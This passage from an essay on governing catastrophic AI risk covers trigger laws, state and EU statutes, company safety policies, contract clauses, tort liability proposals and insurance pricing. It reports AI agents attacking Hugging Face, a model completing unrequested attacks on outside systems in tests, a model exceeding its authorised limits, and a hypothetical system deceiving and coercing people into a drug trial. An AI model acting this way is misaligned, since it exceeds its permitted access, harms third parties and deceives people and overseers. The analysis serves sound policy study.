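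Winter and Bullock also explain how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is too wide for them to affect the argument much. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. They concede that this gives unelected officials more power and that the US Supreme Court has recently limited such delegation.

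They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. A government that can quickly shut a dangerous company out of its supply chains can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and they believe the US Department of War did so in its contract dispute with Anthropic. This is a stronger objection to drafting emergency powers in advance than the general worry about overregulation. Such powers are still needed in a real emergency, but the risk of misuse makes the choice of certifier and the expiry date more important.

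### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to make a decision but not to examine the evidence. The clause can reassure people who fear that a temporary measure will become permanent, but some measures become permanent anyway. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The ten-year federal ban on assault weapons did expire, in 2004, because Congress did not renew it.

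Drafters of a trigger rule also have to decide when its time limit begins. If it begins when the law passes, the rule may expire just before anyone needs it. A dormant duty imposes little burden, so it can remain law, with the time limit beginning when the duty takes effect. For example, an order to shut down an AI system could end after 30 days unless the legislature extended it. A government's promise to pay losses above a stated amount could work the same way.

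The US Congress is debating a different kind of expiry date. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported on a draft that would set federal rules for AI and override state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that states could not respond to new dangers during that time. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the three years would cover the most dangerous period.

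The draft became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary on 19 November of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes by 1 December. For now, the American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states.

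### How existing laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Help that consists only of publicly available information does not count. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the threshold at 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030.

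New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The New York and California laws both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

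The thresholds are low compared with the losses that most worry AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a disaster of roughly the statutory size was more likely than not to happen by 2050. The definition of catastrophic risk puts human extinction in the same category as a cyberattack that a group of insurers could pay for. The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm that builds up gradually. If chatbots contributed to 1,000 separate deaths, none would meet the threshold.

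Neither state defines "material" numerically. A developer might decide that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster is immaterial and leave it out of its plans, and a regulator would have no figure to cite against that decision. The laws specify a minimum size of harm without a minimum probability, and courts have disagreed about how likely a remote danger must be to count.

The incident reports may also leave out some important near misses. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's critical safety incidents include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that results in death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not qualify. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a developer could dispute any of this.

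The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without a threshold of deaths or damage. It is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

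The European definition can cover slow harm to democracy, which the American ones cannot, but it gives developers a less clear idea of what it covers. Both European and American computing thresholds can miss models like DeepSeek's, whose base model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ or so operations to train, based on its published size and training data. That is below either threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, while California's technology department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

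### What companies did when their own rules applied

These laws let developers decide much of what an if-then rule requires once its condition is met. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. How strict the laws are therefore depends on what commitments companies are willing to keep.

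In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic promised to pause developing its models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in 2024, an "escape clause" that would release a company from its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. This makes sense for a single company, since pausing alone could give the lead to a less careful competitor. But the leading developers are usually close together, so a promise to pause only with a clear lead will rarely apply.

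OpenAI kept its thresholds, and one of its models reached the highest. Its 2024 framework allowed it to continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or below, and to release it only if that risk was "medium" or below. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

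The 2024 thresholds applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so they allowed the release of a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough, although someone who had read only the word "critical" might have expected development to stop. OpenAI judged both the capability and the safeguards itself. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the cyber safeguards switched off, and in 29.2% of the simulated runs the model completed an unrequested attack on systems outside its task. The Institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release had begun. An outside certifier with the power to delay a release would have had to give its verdict before the release began.

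Both companies acted as though their rules had some value. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, half a year after withdrawing its pledge, and in September OpenAI shelved the successor to Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. But Anthropic acted after its models had broken into real organisations, and OpenAI's August restrictions followed the attack on Hugging Face, so incidents seem to have influenced the companies at least as much as the conditions for action they had set in writing.

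### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a commercial contract that Microsoft's rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if OpenAI achieved it. Microsoft had become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies" in 2019. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI, although OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

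The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to repair it. A 2023 agreement reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a system could transform society while earning little, and a merely popular product could eventually earn $100 billion. The phrase "able to generate" also meant that someone still had to judge what a system could do, which the profit figure was supposed to make unnecessary.

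In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They also made less depend on that verification, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to last until 2030.

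The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect.

The trigger never fired, and the parties replaced it with dates and a cap on payments. This was probably sensible for them, since investors can value a payment that ends in 2030 far more easily than one that ends when a panel recognises AGI. But the original clause was also meant to keep the most powerful technology out of one company's commercial control, and the public had no say when the two companies removed it. Because the parties to a contract can generally change it whenever they both agree, a trigger that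 protects outsiders is safe only if some outsider has the right to block changes to it.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI developer promises to give people outside the company part of its profits if those profits ever exceed a stated share of the world's economic output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company promises 1% of any annual profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion (0.1% and 1% of world output) and 20% of any profit above $1.2 trillion. It would owe about $371 billion on a profit of $3 trillion and nothing on a profit of $100 billion.

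Companies can agree to this clause most easily while nobody knows which of them, if any, will earn a windfall. A company that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $3 trillion gives up about $371 million on average by signing, and it may gain goodwill with employees and governments. If the chance rises to 1 in 10, signing costs $37 billion on average, and shareholders will object.

OpenAI's history suggests how such a promise might end. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, well before any investor had reached a cap. A windfall clause would be harder to remove if it gave a separate charity an enforceable right to the money, though a company could still try to move its profits into a business that had not signed. The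 clause would also share only profits, and a developer whose system caused a societal-scale loss might have none left.

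## Can liability deter a harm larger than anyone could pay for?

Liability gives a judgment-proof developer, which cannot pay for all the harm it causes, too little reason to be careful. Suppose the developer in the Hand formula example, with its 1 in 100,000 annual chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, is worth $50 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500,000. The formula requires the developer to take an $8 million precaution that removes the danger, but if it considers only its own money, it will spend at most $500,000.

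Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that such a developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A precaution that reduced the loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society $9 million a year on average, but the developer would go bankrupt either way. Insurance adds only a little to what victims can collect. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, estimated that existing policies cover at most around $10 billion. With that much cover, the developer and its insurer would together expect to lose $600,000 a year.

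Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes closing the gap through tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. Weil would make developers of dangerous AI systems pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. After a near miss, he would also charge them for the catastrophe that could have happened.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

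AI developers can already be sued. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that no US law exempts software from this duty.

Negligence is hard to prove because, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Not building the system does not count as a precaution. Similarly, when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip required such a heavy car. An outsider may also struggle to find out what a developer did, because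 developers' practices are often highly opaque, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

Product liability has a similar weakness. A person who blames a product's design usually has to show that the company could reasonably have designed it differently. The rules also cover only products a company sells. OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so the rules might not apply to that attack.

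Weil would instead use the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. This is a form of strict liability, under which the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. It applies to uncommon activities that create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks judges could extend the rule to AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals, but he told AXRP that he does not expect them to do so unprompted.

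Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan points out that dangerous AI capabilities will stop being uncommon as more companies release them, and that judges would have trouble saying which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may qualify, but a model that finds flaws in software is harder to classify because it helps both attackers and defenders. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the attacks it aided and receive no credit for those it helped prevent. Weil would rather have governments subsidise those benefits than excuse developers from paying for harm.

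Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers would seem to qualify. That inference would give Hugging Face much of what it could gain from strict liability.

He also thinks negligence gives companies at risk of bankruptcy a better incentive to be careful. Suppose the $50 billion developer could halve its chance of disaster for $400,000 a year. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $250,000, so the developer would not take it. Under negligence, the precaution might count as reasonable care. The developer would then avoid liability altogether and save the full $500,000, so it would take the precaution. This advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is, and it disappears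 for any precaution that costs more than $500,000, so neither rule would give the developer a reason to spend $8 million.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil would award them after a compensable near miss, meaning one whose victims the developer can afford to compensate. In the example, the developer bears $500,000 of the $10 million expected loss, which leaves $9.5 million a year that nobody could collect. A simplified version of his calculation is

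award = expected uncollectable loss ÷ chance of a compensable near miss

If the chance of a near miss is 1% a year, the award is $950 million, and the developer can expect to pay $9.5 million a year in punitive damages. Adding the original $500,000 brings its expected liability to the full $10 million, so the $8 million precaution becomes worth buying.

If the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 10,000, the award has to be $95 billion. That is more than the developer has, so the punitive damages, like the loss they were supposed to replace, can't be collected in full. The award stays within $50 billion only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. That ratio rises to 199 if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and to about 12,000 for human extinction, which Posner prices at $600 trillion. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that usually begin with small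 failures, and badly for a system that behaves well until it is capable of causing a disaster.

Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the bill among the people who were hurt:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected loss that nobody could collect. CP is that plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the system. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0 if they would leave that risk unchanged, in which case the plaintiff gets no punitive damages. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries.

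This is meant to stop a developer from eliminating near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. If near misses become rarer, CT falls and each award grows, so the developer's expected bill stays the same. But this protection fails once the awards exceed what the developer can pay. In the example, reducing the chance of a near miss from 1% to 1 in 10,000 would cut the developer's expected punitive damages from $9.5 million a year to at most $5 million, even though the risk of the $1 trillion loss would be unchanged.

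Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives $20 million in punitive damages.

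That award is too small unless the near miss was certain to happen. If the failed trial had a 10% chance of happening, the developer could expect to pay only $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, so the correct award would be $20 billion. The full formula gives $20 billion if CT is the harm a developer should have expected beforehand, and $2 billion if CT is the harm that actually occurred. Weil describes CT both ways, but his aim of making developers pay for the risk they create requires the first definition. The jury would then have to estimate another uncertain number.

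### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could make this work. Near misses correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation case by case, without much of the relevant information, and their estimates would vary widely. A developer might then decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than good safety research.

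In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts part of the first objection, conceding that developers will have too little reason to prevent a type of catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by near misses. Elsewhere he argues that even a few near misses would be enough, and that in principle none has to occur as long as developers expect one. For this to work, a legislature would have to announce the rule in advance, because judges can only decide the cases people bring.

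The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the jury's task would be. It is a plausible near miss, but experts could disagree about whether a similar failure might have led to a catastrophe, and the award would depend on whose estimate of the probability the jury accepted.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk requires an estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. The jury must still judge, without using hindsight, what the developer should have known when it deployed the system. Weil suggests that safety researchers test how capable a system is of causing particular disasters and how likely it is to try.

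He also told AXRP that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't tend to award too much or too little. This would be true if developers could pay any award, but they can't. Suppose the right award is $40 billion and the jury is equally likely to choose $10 billion or $70 billion. The average award is $40 billion, but a developer worth $50 billion would pay only $30 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule called "foom liability". A court would check a list of ways in which AI could kill everyone, and damages would rise steeply with each item that applied. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary because many items are matters of degree and some are more important than others. But he accepts that a legislature could enact a formula if someone found one whose inputs a jury could easily measure.

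An economic model by Chen et al. gives some support to both sides. In the model, making AI companies pay damages greater than the actual harm for ordinary losses can stop them from giving their products too much autonomy. But if a company can direct research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule produces the best result, and regulation may do better. This fits the worry that damages for small accidents mostly encourage companies to prevent small accidents.

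### Trout's alternative

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a separate regime for Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A law could define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the target, such as a power grid. Frontier developers would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for the resulting harm, as nuclear operators do in the United States.

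Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, and the developer would lose most of its usual defences. Compensation would be quicker and more predictable, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same accident. Ramakrishnan points out another drawback, which is that plaintiffs have less reason to investigate a company if they don't have to show it did something wrong. Some studies have found that the bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do.

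**Exclusive** liability means that victims could sue only the developer. If a hospital's AI system set off a Critical AI Occurrence, nobody could sue the hospital. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent such events most cheaply, especially as systems become more autonomous. Making only one company liable would also reduce the number of lawsuits and the accumulation risk for insurers. But the hospital would have less reason to heed the developer's warnings, and its patients would lose a second source of compensation.

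Under limited liability, the developer would owe nothing above a fixed cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap above that limit need not weaken deterrence. Trout would set the cap well above the developer's expected ability to pay and require it to buy insurance. He thinks that a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead developers to do less work without making them more careful. With a fully insured cap of $200 billion, the developer and its insurers would bear $2 million of the $10 million expected loss, which is four times as much as before but only a fifth of the total. If the disaster happened, the remaining $800 billion would fall on the victims or the state. The cap is also about 20 times the largest policies that Weil describes, so insurers might be unable to provide the cover.

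Weil rejects a cap on liability for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but he wants developers to bear the tail risk so that they have a reason to reduce it. He doesn't trust regulation to control the risk above a cap, because he thinks nobody can write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe.

For losses above what insurers can cover, Trout would have developers pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. In the example, this would be about $8 million for each year of risk. Experts would estimate the risk in a survey, and they would earn more for answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, experts do best under this rule by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same.

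The fee has a clear advantage over punitive damages because a developer knows what it owes in advance and pays whether or not a near miss occurs. But someone has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong. A rough estimate can be good enough to set a fee but too weak to justify a ban, so Weil goes too far in arguing that a government able to estimate the risk accurately could simply decide whether to allow the system. Even so, expert estimates differ so much that the fee might be hundreds of times too high or too low.

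### Obstacles in present law

An injured person who can prove negligence may still lose because the harm was not foreseeable. Developers have warned publicly that AI could cause a disaster, so they can hardly call the general danger a surprise. But the details will almost certainly surprise them, and the result may depend on how a judge describes what happened. For example, a developer could foresee that an AI agent might break into another company's computers, but might not have foreseen that hundreds of agents would attack a company that hosts AI models to find out how a test was scored.

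Courts usually require only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, but they apply this rule inconsistently. Abungu (2026) recommends that judges recognise a duty of care across whole categories of AI cases instead of deciding foreseeability case by case. They would then examine in detail whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. This would prevent some early dismissals without making developers liable for every consequence of their work.

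Claims against a developer become harder to win when somebody else misuses the system. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) covers both harm that AI models inflict and harm that people use them to inflict. In the second case, a court has to decide whether the user's choice relieves the developer of responsibility. Ramakrishnan quotes a ruling that a dangerous instrument does not automatically create liability when a third party uses it illegally.

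Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists used its open-weight model to make a biological weapon. The court could not do so if the developer's published methods merely helped a competitor catch up, and a third company then cut corners to stay ahead.

Often several companies are involved, such as one that trains a model, another that adapts it and a third that sells it. In most US states, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. This helps if one of them is bankrupt, but Weil estimates that it raises the largest collectable loss less than tenfold.

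The law on punitive damages is a bigger obstacle to Weil's plan. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness, and judges could not easily drop this requirement for AI alone. The US Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, each participant would receive $900,000, and the developer would pay $90 million instead of $2 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include almost everyone a catastrophe might have killed.

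Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's dishonest scheme could have cost its victim far more. The award made the defendant pay for harm that did not happen, but the defendant had acted in bad faith and the potential victim was the plaintiff itself. Weil thinks a statute warning developers in advance could solve part of the constitutional problem, because the Court is partly concerned with fair notice.

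The usual rules for valuing deaths would also make the damages too low. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can recover what the victim's life was worth to the victim. If a court applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. Weil does not expect a court to apply it that literally, but he wants states to change the rule because it undervalues ordinary deaths too.

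Bankruptcy can weaken even an award that survives all this. In a US liquidation, ordinary creditors are paid before anyone receives punitive damages. A developer could also move its most dangerous work to a subsidiary. If the subsidiary had only $1 billion, its expected loss from the $1 trillion disaster would fall from $500,000 to $10,000 a year. Courts sometimes reject such arrangements. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to resolve claims over its talcum powder through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, and judges rejected every attempt, most recently in 2025.

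### Recent lawsuits and statutes

The first major lawsuits over general-purpose AI models concern much smaller harms. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of its safety researchers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of a similar case proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product. These cases may make it easier to sue over an individual death, but neither addresses whether a developer must pay for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided.

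The new state laws on catastrophic risk add little to what victims can recover. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for at most $1 million per violation, though a violation might help an injured person prove negligence. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for ordinary injuries. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so victims don't have to prove the developer was careless. But a developer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, and that may well be true of a new kind of AI failure.

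Weil wants legislatures to act because he doubts that courts will change the law on punitive damages, but he admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US experts about 11 types of legal and policy measure. The experts were doubtful about most of them and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They preferred voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. However, they answered in early 2025, well before AI agents broke into the systems of real companies.

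## How can an insurer price an event that has never happened?

Trout's liability regime would require frontier developers to buy insurance against disasters that might cost $200 billion, and insurers would have to price that cover with no past claims to go on. They faced a similar problem in 1957, when they began covering American nuclear plants while hardly any existed. They charged cautious premiums and returned part of the money if claims stayed low. But they provided only $60 million of cover per plant, and reactors in different states rarely fail together, whereas one defect in an AI model could reach thousands of customers on the same day.

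### What a premium pays for

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of capital. Capital is the money an insurer keeps for bad years. Investors want a return on it because they could have invested it elsewhere.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit (maximum payout) of $10 million each, and every customer has a 1% chance each year of claiming the full limit. The expected loss is $100 million a year, whether or not the losses are connected. If they are independent, about ten customers claim in a typical year, and the 1-in-200-year loss is about $190 million. This is the amount that a year's claims should exceed no more than once in 200 years, on average. If a single defect would hit every customer at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so its 1-in-200-year loss is $10 billion.

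The table assumes that the insurer holds enough capital, on top of the expected loss, to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, and that its investors want a return of 8% a year.

| | Independent losses | Losses that all fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Capital above the expected loss | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $7 million | $792 million |
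| Expenses | $30 million | $30 million |
| Premium per policy | $137,000 | $922,000 |

In the second case a firm would have to pay $922,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $100,000, and most firms would rather keep the risk. An insurer and its customers can therefore agree exactly on the probability and still not find a price that suits both.

Most real risks fall between these extremes. If n is the number of policies, ρ the correlation between any two of them and σ the standard deviation of one policy's loss (how far it typically strays from the average), the standard deviation of the total is

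σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here σ is about $1 million, so the total typically differs from its expected value by $31 million if ρ is zero. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to $104 million. Selling 100,000 policies instead of 1,000 reduces the variation per policy by 90% if the policies are independent, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.01.

Not knowing the probability has a similar effect. Suppose the 1,000 losses are independent, but the insurer thinks the risk is the same for every customer and equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $190 million to about $300 million, because an insurer that underestimates one customer's risk underestimates everyone's.

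Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993) that underwriters, the employees who assess and price risks, tend to charge more when they are unsure of the odds. But competition can push prices down. If five insurers put a risk at 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.5%, the most optimistic one can quote the lowest price and win the customer, even if the true figure is 1%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that critics of the industry have documented insurers underpricing risks to gain market share. If a catastrophe has never happened, the optimistic insurer has no past losses to show that its price is too low.

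### One failure, thousands of claims

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and shutting down hospital appointment systems. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10–20% of that. This was an example of accumulation risk, and insurers absorbed the losses comfortably. But the update only stopped computers from working, and an AI agent with access to a company's accounts could do much more damage.

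If many users rely on the same AI model, it could cause many losses at once in the same way. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly, and that it resembles terrorism or a pandemic more than ordinary accidents.

Insurers normally pass their largest risks to reinsurers, who sell insurance to insurers and balance unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. But companies in both places may use the same AI model, so one fault could cause losses in both at once. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, points out that claims can also spread across different kinds of policy. An insurer that treats its cyber and professional liability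 policies as separate pools may discover that both depended on one model.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to record which models their customers use. Insurers would then at least know how many policies one failure could affect. An insurer could also limit its total payout for any one event. If that limit were $500 million and all 1,000 customers in the example claimed in full, each would receive $500,000 instead of $10 million. The insurer would survive, but its customers would have very little cover against a failure that affected them all.

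### What the capital rules and annual policies leave out

The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which is the source of the 1-in-200-year loss benchmark. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU. It provides little guidance on events rarer than 1 in 200 years.

Suppose each customer's 1% risk now combines a 0.6% chance of a separate failure and a 0.4% chance of a defect that hits everyone. The expected loss is still about $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 in 250 chance each year of losing $10 billion. Its 1-in-200-year loss is only about $150 million, less than if all the losses were independent, because the shared defect is too rare to affect that figure. Supervisors also expect insurers to examine dangers that a standard calculation misses. Still, an insurer that holds capital only for the 1-in-200-year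 loss can charge less than a competitor that prepares for the defect.

The same threshold would separate the AI disasters an insurer should hold capital for from those it could ignore. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, which is about 4% a year if the risk is spread evenly. An insurer that believed this forecast should hold capital for whatever share of the disaster its policies would cover. The experts' estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 imply a chance of about 1 in 450 a year with rapid AI progress and 1 in 5,600 with slow progress, so an insurer could leave that event out of its capital calculation in either case.

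Annual premiums leave out much of the long-term risk. If the chance of a $10 million loss is 0.1% this year and doubles every year, the expected loss is $10,000 in the first year and $320,000 in the sixth. An insurer selling a one-year policy now needs to charge only for the $10,000, because it can raise the price or leave the market at each renewal. A low premium today is therefore poor evidence that insurers consider AI safe in the long run, and it gives a developer little reason to worry about what its future models might do.

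But annual renewal does not always protect the insurer. Some liability policies pay for harm that happened during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. Insurers that sold such policies to asbestos companies in the mid-twentieth century were still paying claims in the twenty-first. If today's AI systems cause harm that develops slowly, insurers could likewise face claims on today's policies decades from now.

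### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner listed nine conditions that make a risk insurable. Jia and colleagues used them to assess generative AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a somewhat predictable pattern | Systems fail in unforeseen ways, and tools for checking them are immature |
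| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Malicious or faulty code could disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Regulatory fines and large misinformation incidents can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Claims are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce, though probably not for long |
| Information | The insurer knows roughly as much about the risk as the customer | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and their safeguards |
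| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
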